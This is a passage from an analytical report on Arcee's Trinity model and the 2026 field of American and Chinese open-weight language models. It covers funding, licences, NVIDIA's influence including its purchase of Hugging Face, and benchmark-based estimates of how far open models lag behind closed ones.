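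The $150 million is three times what Arcee had raised before and more than seven times the $20 million it had spent on its 2025 models. McQuade also said that Arcee had $30 million in the bank when it committed to that spending, so the $20 million was two thirds of its cash but less than half of everything it had raised. Arcee can now afford several attempts at a large model, but it still has less than a tenth of Reflection's funding.

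Trinity's known usage can hardly justify a valuation of $1 billion. Investors were more likely paying for a team that had trained a large model cheaply, the connection with the Department of Energy and the growing demand for open models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) gives some evidence of that demand. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for services that offer open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. But much of the interest was in Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, so the growth helps Arcee only if enough of these customers have a reason to prefer an American model.

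Arcee also depends heavily on NVIDIA. Dina reported that NVIDIA was buying Hugging Face, which had recently become the exclusive distributor of Arcee's model weights. NVIDIA would then own Arcee's distributor as well as supply its chips and compete with it through the Nemotron models.

McQuade told Fortune that the United States was far ahead in closed models but had "kind of dropped the ball on open source", and that Arcee wanted to catch up with the Chinese. He named Zhipu AI's GLM Flash as the model Arcee was chasing, probably meaning GLM-5.3-Flash. That model first appeared anonymously as Ox Alpha and won enthusiastic reviews from developers before Zhipu AI confirmed in late August that it had built it. A Flash model is a target well below the largest Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

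The target is realistic but demanding on price. Zhipu AI said it would charge $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. An agent with the same ratio of input to output tokens as Thinking had on OpenRouter would cost about a third less to run on GLM-5.3-Flash than on Trinity. Price had been Trinity's main advantage over closed models, and Arcee was now trying to match a Chinese model that was cheaper than its own.

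In mid-September, Trinity Large was still Arcee's largest model. VentureBeat had reported in April that the company would use lessons from Trinity Large to improve its small models, Mini and Nano, partly by distillation. Arcee has to pay for both this work and a trillion-parameter model for scientists, though an improved small model would compete more directly with GLM Flash.

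## Other American open-weight models of 2026

When Arcee announced its new funding in September 2026, it no longer had the largest or strongest American open-weight model. NVIDIA had released a larger and stronger one in June. In July, Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a model more than twice Trinity's size. Reflection AI, Meta and Amazon also published model weights before the end of the year.

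The table lists the main releases since August 2025 by date, with Trinity for comparison. Olmo 3.1 and Gemma 4 31B are dense models, so they use all their parameters for every token.

| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Published besides the finished model | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, larger model (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion, 5 billion active | Model card | Closed models and investors |
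| Olmo 3.1 (Ai2) | December 2025 | 32 billion | Base models, data, code, intermediate versions | Philanthropy, public grants, NVIDIA |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | 32 billion, 3 billion active | Base model, recipes, part of the data | Chip sales |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | March 2026 | 120 billion, 12 billion active | Base model, recipes, part of the data | Chip sales |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking (Arcee) | April 2026 | 398 billion, 13 billion active | Base models, technical report | Venture capital |
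| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | April 2026 | 31 billion | Base model | Advertising and cloud services |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June 2026 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | Base model, recipes, part of the data | Chip sales |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | July 2026 | 975 billion, 41 billion active | Model card | Venture capital and a customisation service |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | October 2026 | About 500 billion | Fine-tuning recipes, testing tools, a helper model | Venture capital, some of it from NVIDIA |

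### GPT-OSS and Olmo before Trinity

OpenAI released the two GPT-OSS models on 5 August 2025, one day after Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and were licensed under Apache 2.0. The larger one fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the standard setup for Trinity needs eight larger chips. Companies could therefore download an American reasoning model on permissive terms eight months before Arcee offered Trinity-Large-Thinking.

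GPT-OSS was a poorer starting point for adaptation than Trinity Large, for which Arcee published two base versions. OpenAI published only the finished models, so anyone who trains GPT-OSS further has to work on top of OpenAI's post-training.

Ai2 publishes far more than either company. It released Olmo 3 under Apache 2.0 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and improved the larger model in December. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* explains that the institute wants people to have the whole "model flow", meaning every dataset, stage and intermediate version needed to create or change the model. A researcher can read the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning and trace a behaviour back to the training data behind it, which nobody outside Arcee can do with Trinity.

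Users who want this openness have to accept a smaller model. Ai2 compared its 32-billion-parameter model with others of similar size, such as Qwen 3 32B, and said it was narrowing the gap with them. It had used about a sixth of the 36 trillion training tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen 3. Olmo is the right choice for a researcher or an auditor, but it was never a candidate for the strongest American model.

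The December update still suggests that Arcee could improve Trinity's ability to follow precise instructions. Ai2 continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 chip-hours, and the model's score on IFBench, which tests that ability, rose by more than 20 points. IFBench was one of Trinity's weakest tests, and 113,000 chip-hours is a small fraction of what Arcee used for its main run. Trinity is twelve times as large as Ai2's model, so the same training would need more computation, and Trinity might not improve as much.

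### Nemotron 3

NVIDIA made the most sustained effort of any American company. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) announced the family in December 2025 and promised three sizes, along with the training software, the recipes and all the data NVIDIA had the right to redistribute. Nano came out that month, Super followed in March 2026, and NVIDIA dates the release of Ultra to 4 June. In August it added Lightning, a model of Nano's size designed for fast, routine work by agents.

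#### Nemotron is not an adapted Qwen

NVIDIA's technical papers contradict an April 2026 report that described Nemotron as a set of adapted Qwen models. If the report were true, Trinity would have had much less American competition. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its own base model on 20 trillion tokens, with an architecture it had already used for Super. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) traces the smallest model's design to Nemotron-H, an earlier NVIDIA research model.

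The mistake is understandable because the first generation of Nemotron models was adapted from another company's model, though that model was Llama, not Qwen. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet last updated in August 2026, the change came on 18 August 2025 with a 9-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had trained from scratch. Several of the reward models that NVIDIA still publishes, which score other models' answers during reinforcement learning, are adapted from Qwen. NVIDIA's product page also stated that Nemotron models "are built on top of frontier open models", which the fact sheet notes contradicts the company's other descriptions.

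NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate some of the training text. One Qwen3 model turned statements from Wikipedia-style articles into quiz questions. A larger one summarised 5.4 million American court cases and wrote out the reasoning for multiple-choice questions about moral situations. A cautious buyer would want to examine the moral questions in particular, since training on a Chinese model's answers can pass on its slant.

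Nemotron has more disclosed Chinese material in it than Trinity does, but the comparison is unfair to NVIDIA, which names the models that wrote its synthetic text and publishes the new datasets. A buyer can inspect the questions Qwen wrote for Nemotron and decide whether they matter. Arcee and DatologyAI have neither named the models that wrote Trinity Large's synthetic text nor published the datasets.

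#### How Ultra differs from Trinity Large

Both companies wanted a model that could process long texts efficiently. Arcee gave most of Trinity's attention layers a window of 4,096 tokens, while NVIDIA replaced most of the attention layers in its own model with Mamba-2 layers. A Mamba layer keeps a single summary of fixed size and updates it with every new token, instead of keeping a record of each earlier token.

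A fixed summary loses details, and NVIDIA acknowledges that Mamba layers alone are weak at retrieving one specific fact from a long text. It therefore placed ordinary attention layers at intervals among them. The combination seems to work well. NVIDIA reports that Ultra scored 95% at a million tokens on RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts. Trinity's base model scored 0.42 out of 1 at that length on a different retrieval test. The two scores aren't directly comparable, and Arcee had trained its model for only about a quarter of that length.

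Ultra has 512 experts in each expert layer and uses 22 of them for each token. The model first compresses the list of numbers that represents a token from 8,192 numbers to 2,048, and the experts work on the shorter list. NVIDIA says this allows four times as many experts for the same computation. Ultra still uses 10% of its parameters for each token, compared with 3.25% for Trinity, and requires about four times as much computation per token.

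The companies also made opposite choices about precision. When Arcee's experts collapsed, its engineers switched most of the arithmetic from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA trained most of Ultra with 4-bit numbers, keeping the last 16 layers and some sensitive parts at higher precision. To measure the effect of the lower precision, researchers copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to 16-bit numbers and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The difference in training error between the copies and the original stayed below 0.4% on average.

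Ultra's training also became unstable late in the run. NVIDIA checked whether low precision was responsible, but a copy trained with 16-bit numbers became unstable in the same way. NVIDIA had the resources to run this test partway through training a 550-billion-parameter model, while Arcee had to change six things at once and still does not know which of them worked.

#### Speed and scores

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that Ultra generates text 5.9 times as fast as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5-397B, with about the same accuracy. These ratios probably overstate Ultra's advantage. NVIDIA ran Ultra on its own software, TensorRT-LLM, and the competitors on vLLM, so some of the difference may come from the software. All the tests used NVIDIA's number format on NVIDIA's chips. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from deeplearning.ai,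 puts Ultra's speed at about 183 tokens a second and calls it the fastest open-weight model of comparable intelligence. Trinity ran at about 131 tokens a second in May.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, NVIDIA measured Ultra at between 65% and 70.4%, depending on which of five agent programs it used. Arcee measured Trinity at 63.2%. Ultra scored higher in the area where Arcee had conceded most, but its lead was fairly small for a model that uses four times as much computation per token.

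NVIDIA also trained its models on material resembling the benchmarks. It created a large set of new questions modeled on the practice questions that come with many public tests, and did not use the questions reserved for scoring. In an experiment on a Nemotron base model, adding this material raised the score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 30.8 to 41.9, but raised the MMLU-Pro score by only 1.8 points. This method is legitimate and very different from training on the test questions themselves, which Meta was accused of doing. Still, the size of the GPQA gain from training on questions in the right format calls for care in comparing Nemotron's scores with those of models that had no such training.

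#### Licences, and data that is only partly open

NVIDIA released Nano and Super under its own licence, which allows commercial use but which the Open Source Initiative has not approved. In April, Trinity's Apache licence was therefore simpler for a company's lawyers. That advantage lasted until June, when NVIDIA released Ultra under OpenMDW-1.1, the permissive licence that Arcee adopted two months later. NVIDIA did not extend the new licence to Nano or Super.

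The download pages for Nano, Super and Ultra link to the licence on a separate page instead of including a copy, so whoever controls that page could change the terms without altering the models' files. NVIDIA recommends checking this before relying on the licence. A careful user would save a copy of the terms on the day of the download.

NVIDIA's claim to publish its training data needs more qualification. It offers over 10 trillion tokens of text for the main training and about 50 million examples for post-training. Most of the post-training material has a licence that allows anyone to reuse it, provided they credit the source. The main web, mathematics and code collections have a much stricter agreement:

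- A company may use the data only to train its own AI systems and may not pass it on.
- NVIDIA grants no rights to any copyrighted text the data may contain.
- Either side may end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the company has 14 days to delete its copies.

NVIDIA nevertheless calls Nemotron "truly open source" on its product page. According to the fact sheet, Nemotron is not open source in the sense used by the Open Source Initiative, and "open weights" or "open model" would be a better term. Nemotron is still considerably more open than Trinity. A hospital, for example, can apply to NVIDIA for access to much of Nemotron's training data, while Arcee has released none of Trinity's on any terms.

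### Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4, in several sizes up to 31 billion parameters, in the same week as Trinity-Large-Thinking. Earlier Gemma models had their own terms of use and a list of prohibited uses, which still apply to models derived from them. One of NVIDIA's safety filters, adapted from Gemma 3, is subject to those conditions in addition to its own licence. Google put Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, so Arcee's licence gave it no advantage over its strongest American competitor, even at launch.

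Gemma 4 31B scored higher than Trinity on Artificial Analysis's index and ran on one chip, but Google did not offer a large open-weight model. A free model with several hundred billion parameters would compete with Google's best models, which it sells access to under the name Gemini. A company that wanted a large American base model therefore still had reason to consider Arcee in April and May.

### July: Inkling and Laguna

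Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its first open-weight model, on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and accepts images and sound as well as text. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as Arcee used.

In an unusually modest announcement, *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab describes its model as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommends it as a base for customisation. Arcee did not present Trinity that way in April.

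Thinking Machines Lab also trained Inkling for customers who would use it in unfamiliar programs. During training, the lab randomly varied the tools and the format for calling them so that the model would not depend on any one arrangement. Trinity needs an agent program that preserves its earlier reasoning and reads two particular formats. It is hard to tell how much the variation helped Inkling, because Thinking Machines did not publish a comparison with a model trained without it.

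On Design Arena, people compare web apps without knowing which model built them. Inkling's rating there was 1,257, the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and 18 points below GLM-5.2's. In April, Trinity's Product Hunt slogan had described it as equal to Opus 4.6. By July an American open-weight model had actually matched Opus 4.6 on one practical test, although Anthropic had released better models in the meantime.

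Customers can adapt Inkling through Tinker, the company's paid service for training models. To demonstrate this, the company asked Inkling to retrain itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training examples, ran the job on Tinker and tested the result. A model that can do this could let businesses without specialists customise their own AI, and Arcee hopes to win the same kind of customer.

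Poolside, a start-up that specialises in AI for programmers, also released its Laguna models in 2026. Laguna is a more natural choice than Trinity for a company that cannot use Chinese models and mainly needs a model for programming.

### October and after: Beam, Muse Spark Open and Ergo

The pace of releases picked up in the autumn. On 7 October, the news site Semafor reported in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) that several Western companies had released open models within a week.

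Reflection AI introduced Beam on 5 October and published the weights eleven days later. Reflection had far more money than Arcee, which allowed a larger training run. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reported that the run lasted two months and used several thousand high-end chips. Arcee used 2,048 chips for 33 days. Reflection also wrote software that detected certain faults in the data, returned the model to an earlier state and resumed training. The company said its chips were almost never idle.

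Beam has about 500 billion parameters, only a quarter more than Trinity, but Reflection published more to help people use it. The release includes recipes for further training and tools that measure how a change affects the model's abilities and safeguards. A company that trains the model to be better at programming can check whether it also refuses fewer dangerous requests.

Reflection also provides a small helper model that makes Beam cheaper to run. The helper quickly drafts the next few tokens, and Beam checks them together, which takes less time than writing them one by one. Beam keeps the draft up to the first token it would have written differently, then continues from there.

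Meta released Muse Spark Open the same month, a year and a half after Llama 4. The name reflects how much Meta's policy had changed. In the Llama years its best model was open, but it released Muse Spark as a closed model in April and the open version six months later. Amazon released Ergo late in the year. By then, all of the largest American internet companies that train language models had released open weights, which made it much harder for Arcee to claim that there was no American champion.

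### What each owner gains by publishing

A model that anyone can download earns little by itself, as Arcee's figures show, so companies that publish one need another source of money and a reason to spend it on open-weight models. Some of their reasons are likely to last much longer than others.

#### Selling chips

NVIDIA has the simplest reason to release open models, since every company that downloads one needs hardware to run it. Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3 open models to enable multi-agent systems* (2025) remarked that NVIDIA does not have to worry about earning money from models because it earns it from chips. If a few closed laboratories supplied all the models, NVIDIA would depend on a handful of very powerful customers, and two of the largest, Google and Amazon, design their own chips. Thousands of businesses running open models are a safer market for its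 chips.

The models also promote NVIDIA's other products. The compressed version of Ultra uses NVIDIA's 4-bit format and runs on the company's last three generations of data-centre chips. NVIDIA also sells a packaged version of its models, which companies must license at a list price of $4,500 per chip per year.

This motive does not depend on Nemotron being the best model, since NVIDIA also sells chips to people who run Qwen or Trinity. For the same reason, NVIDIA could end the programme and save the cost of training its own models if other developers supplied enough good open ones. It also sells chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, which may dislike a supplier giving away a competing product.

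#### Selling cloud computing or customisation

Amazon rents out computers, so it too gains when businesses run models themselves. It has less reason than NVIDIA to publish model weights, though, because a customer can download Ergo and run it on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon would lose no computing revenue by offering the model only on its own service. Its best reason for publishing the weights is probably that customers trust a supplier more when they know they can leave.

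Thinking Machines Lab sells training on Tinker, and its open model, Inkling, gives customers something to train. They can take the finished model elsewhere, which makes them more willing to put their own data and effort into it. But Tinker offered Qwen and Llama models before Inkling existed, so the company could go back to relying on other companies' models if training its own became too expensive. Competitors can also offer to customise Inkling.

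Thinking Machines Lab is in the same business as Arcee but has much more money, and it already had a working service and a larger model. Arcee's remaining advantages are its experience with corporate customers and a model that is cheaper to run.

#### Venture capital

Arcee, Reflection and Poolside all depend on investors. Releasing open weights can make a young company known quickly, and the publicity can be worth more than the revenue the company gives up. Arcee's valuation rose more than fourfold after a release that earned very little.

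Investors will eventually want a profit, however, and a start-up has fewer ways than NVIDIA to earn one from a free model. It may withhold the weights of its next model, run out of money or accept an offer from a larger company. Reflection was discussing such an offer within days of introducing Beam. People who had already downloaded Beam or Trinity would still have them, but would have to look elsewhere for a successor.

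#### Philanthropy and public money

Ai2 is a non-profit institute founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Its purpose is to publish research, and it has no product that competes with its models, so it is the least likely of these developers to close them for commercial reasons. For the same reasons, it has no trade secrets to protect and can publish everything.

Ai2 is limited by its funding. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to its open models, and NVIDIA committed another $77 million. The total of $152 million is near the bottom of the $100 million to $500 million range that Lambert thought an "American DeepSeek" would cost. A grant also has an end date, and the government can decide not to renew it. Arcee receives public support in the form of data and expertise through its partnership with the Department of Energy.

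#### Companies with closed models to protect

OpenAI, Google and Meta can easily afford to release an open-weight model, but each also has a closed one. Open weights can help them attract developers, push down a competitor's prices or respond to political pressure. These benefits are secondary to their main business.

Meta shows how quickly such a policy can change. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness suited Meta because selling access to models was not its business. A year later, after one disappointing release, the company was reconsidering. It still had the advertising revenue to pay for open models, so being able to afford them does not guarantee that a company will keep publishing them.

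### How much depends on NVIDIA

NVIDIA's influence extends well beyond Nemotron. It supplied the chips for Trinity and has invested in Reflection, Thinking Machines Lab, Poolside and Ai2. In March 2026 it also founded the Nemotron Coalition, whose first eight members included Reflection, Thinking Machines Lab and Cursor. The members' promised contributions are vague, and NVIDIA says only that they "may" share their expertise. The first concrete project is a base model for Nemotron 4, which NVIDIA is developing with the French company Mistral. If that plan holds, the next generation of the leading American model family will be partly European. By August, NVIDIA had not released any Nemotron 4 model.

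#### The purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The price is probably a joke, since 129303 is the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji. At the time, the site had more than 18 million users and hosted more than 3 million models, including nearly every model described here.

Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the Hugging Face site would stay open to models from every developer, continue to support other companies' chips and clouds, and not require users to have NVIDIA hardware. Huang also wrote that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had approached NVIDIA about a sale.

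These promises matter a great deal to Arcee, which had just made Hugging Face the exclusive home of its models. A new owner could harm a competitor's model without removing it, by ranking its own models higher in searches or making them work better with the site's tools. NVIDIA has some reason not to do this, because the site would be worth much less if developers distrusted it, and because popular models of any origin increase demand for chips.

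As of 28 October, NVIDIA expected to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether the company could use the site to hurt its rivals. Officials could block the deal, or they could help developers such as Arcee by turning Huang's promises into binding conditions.

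#### The talks with Reflection

NVIDIA might also buy Reflection, one of the few American companies that can train a model of Beam's size. On 10 October the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA was in early talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it outright, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). NVIDIA already had a stake worth $800 million.

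NVIDIA could also hire Reflection's staff and take over its technology without buying the company, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). This could avoid a lengthy competition review. NVIDIA made a similar arrangement with the chip company Groq, and the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether it had done so to escape a merger review.

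A purchase would give Reflection's researchers a secure source of money and chips, but it would leave one fewer independent American developer. The United States no longer relied on Meta alone for open models, as it had in early 2025, but a large share of them now depended on NVIDIA's decisions.

#### Huang's resignation

The risk became more concrete on 12 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Mills (2026) reported it the same morning in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*. NVIDIA's announcement gave no reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor.

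Huang had been the main public advocate of open weights at NVIDIA. He had helped write an open letter on their importance to the economy, and the promises about Hugging Face appeared under his name. The board's new chair, Harvey Jones, said in the announcement that he expected customer commitments and product plans to continue "without interruption". Neither Jones nor Kress mentioned open models.

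NVIDIA still has the same commercial reason to publish models as it did before Huang left, so Nemotron will probably continue for now. The promises about Hugging Face seem less secure. NVIDIA's former chief executive made them in a blog post, and if the deal closes, it will be under a successor the board may not yet have chosen.

### Where Trinity was ahead, and for how long

For nine weeks, until NVIDIA released Ultra, Arcee could fairly say that Trinity was the only reasoning model of its size that an American company had trained from scratch and released on such permissive terms. Two earlier American open-weight models were larger, but neither was a reasoning model. Snowflake, a data company, released Arctic in April 2024 with 480 billion parameters and the same Apache licence, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion.

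Some other American models were at least as open as Trinity. GPT-OSS already had the same licence, and Olmo also came with its data and code. Trinity's terms were better than those of Llama 4 and Nemotron 3 Super, the two American models a large company was most likely to compare it with before Gemma 4 appeared. After June, Nemotron 3 Ultra had an equally permissive licence and came with training recipes and much of its data.

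Arcee's strongest claim is that it built so much with few resources. The table compares estimates of the computation used in each model's main training, based on the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with Trinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.9 |
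| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 5 |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 11 × 10^24 | 8 |

By this estimate, NVIDIA used five times as much computation as Arcee, and Thinking Machines Lab used eight times as much, so it is unsurprising that their models were better. Ai2 used almost the same amount as Arcee, but its Olmo is a small dense model that people can run on one chip and examine completely. Arcee's model is very large and sparse, and it needs eight chips but has room for far more knowledge.

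Trinity's longest-lasting advantage was its price. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* gives median prices for Ultra of $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens, while OpenRouter listed Trinity at $0.22 and $0.85. For an agent with the same mix of input and output tokens as Trinity had on OpenRouter, Ultra would cost about 2.8 times as much per token. A company with simple, repetitive work could still save money with Trinity, but it could save more with a small model, and NVIDIA was offering Lightning free on OpenRouter.

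Arcee's TrueBase, the early version of Trinity Large, is still a better starting point than the base version of NVIDIA's Ultra for researchers studying what a very large model learns before it learns to follow instructions. Arcee trained TrueBase without instruction data, while NVIDIA included examples written as instructions and answers in Ultra's main training. However, some of the rewritten web text in Trinity's training data may take the form of questions and answers, which would make TrueBase less pure than its name suggests.

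## How far apart American and Chinese open models stood in December 2026

Amazon published the weights of Ergo, its large open model, on 1 December 2026. It was the strongest American open-weight model to date, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher and had been available to download for 27 days. American companies had released several much better models since Arcee's launch in April, but Chinese companies had improved theirs too and still had the best one.

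### The Chinese models after April

In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 joint first among open-weight models, with 44 points each on its Intelligence Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was just behind with 43. The best closed model then available, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56. Kimi K2.6 had scored 54 in April, before Artificial Analysis changed its tests.

Moonshot closed that gap with a single release on 16 July, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 57, one point above Opus 4.8 and three below the leader, Claude Fable 5. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

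K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced on 23 October, is the same size as K3 but had more post-training. The extra reinforcement learning focused mainly on coding, 3D design, financial research and long agent tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In Moonshot's own tests, the model solved 65.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot also reported that the share of false claims on its factual stress test fell from 23.4% to 8.3%.

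For most companies, Alibaba's progress with small models probably matters more. On 19 July, Alibaba previewed a version of Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. A month later, a version with only 27 billion scored 52 on the index, as Willison noted with astonishment. That was one point below both Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion).

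The leading Chinese companies were still releasing the weights of their best models, usually after a short delay. Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before releasing the weights on 4 November. In late October, before that release, the highest-scoring open-weight models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. MiniMax had delayed and restricted M2.7 in the spring, but by June its M3 was among the leading open-weight models.

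Few companies can run the best of these models themselves. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, eight times as many as Trinity. Even compressed to 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 1,400 gigabytes. That is too large for the standard machine for running Trinity, which has eight NVIDIA H200 chips and about 1,130 gigabytes of memory.

Moonshot's own service isn't especially cheap either. It charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this is the same as OpenAI's price for GPT-6.1 Sol and half of Anthropic's for Opus 5.5. For an agent with Trinity's mix of input and output on OpenRouter, K3.1 Pro would cost about nine times as much per token as Trinity. In early 2026, the Chinese models were better than Arcee's, and some were about as cheap to run. By the autumn,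 the best Chinese model cost a good deal more.

### Measuring a gap in months

A difference in points is hard to interpret, so several analysts convert it into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this as follows:

1. Take the open-weight model's score and the day its weights came out.
2. Find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had at least that score.
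3. Count the days between the two dates.

K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, 175 days before Ergo's release.

On 3 December, the best Chinese open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps are commonly summarized as three months and six months. The gap grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

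The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026 to compare models over long periods. Its older Intelligence Index is unsuitable for such comparisons because the company keeps replacing the tests in it. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate based on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, so a high score on a hard exam counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

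American open models had fallen further behind the closed frontier, measured in days, since Meta's Llama 3.1. That model, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, was 71 days behind at its release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Ergo had the longest delay of the five, though it was measured against closed models that were improving very quickly.

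### Was the American lag really three months?

Subtracting Kimi's 93 days from Ergo's 177 gives a Chinese lead of 84 days, which Raschka rounds to three months. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were also released exactly 84 days apart. The best closed score rises only when a new release breaks the record, so the method dates an open model by the record-breaking closed release whose score it reaches.

Fable 5 must have scored at least 323, because it matched Ergo, but less than 337, because no closed model reached Kimi's score until September. If Amazon had improved Ergo just enough to pass Fable 5, the comparison date would have been weeks or months later, though a slightly lower score might not have changed it. The 84 days therefore depend as much on Anthropic's release schedule as on the two open models.

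Comparing the models directly gives a shorter minimum for the American lag, 27 days, because K3.1 Pro was already better than Ergo when its weights came out 27 days before Ergo's. The lag was longer if another Chinese model, such as GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had reached Ergo's score of 323 before K3.1 Pro did. Kimi K3 had not, since its 95-day delay puts it level with a closed model from the spring, before any closed model had reached that score.

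Of the two open models, Ergo was 14 points behind Kimi, and Kimi was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model.

Public release dates are also an imperfect guide to what companies could do or what customers could use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. A closed model can also become unavailable after release. Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 as unavailable in mid-June, a week after the launch date Ergo uses.

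### Harder tests and a wider gap

The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the tests. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Opus 5.5 and two points above GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, on which Opus 5.5 again scored 58 but K3.1 Pro scored 46. The gap between them grew from 3 points to 12, though neither model had changed.

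In the new version, 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so models trained for the public tests lose an advantage. The new version also tests different skills. One new coding test grades a model on whether a project's maintainers would accept its change, which is stricter than checking that the code works. Some closed models also lost points, including Gemini 4 Argon, which fell to 50, while GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. The fall in Kimi's score could therefore reflect weaknesses in the newly tested skills as well as training for the old tests.

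Other evidence points to larger differences between models in practice than public benchmarks show. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. Dean Ball had suspected something similar in March, after finding American coding agents much better in use than the benchmarks suggested.

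The table compares these estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Intelligence Index and the same method as Raschka to track 324 open models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its own index.

| Estimate | Open-weight models compared | Behind closed models by |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Ergo | 177 days |
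| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, public tests | Best available | 4 to 6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, private tests | Best available | 8 to 10 months |

A Mozilla report also put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Three to four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag on tests that developers know, but the lag is probably longer on unfamiliar work.

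The trend is less certain. By yaroslavvb's count, the gap was widest with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and narrowest with DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, at 2.2 months. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, it was narrowest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both show a turning point at DeepSeek's releases that winter, but they differ on whether the gap has narrowed since.

### Where Trinity stood

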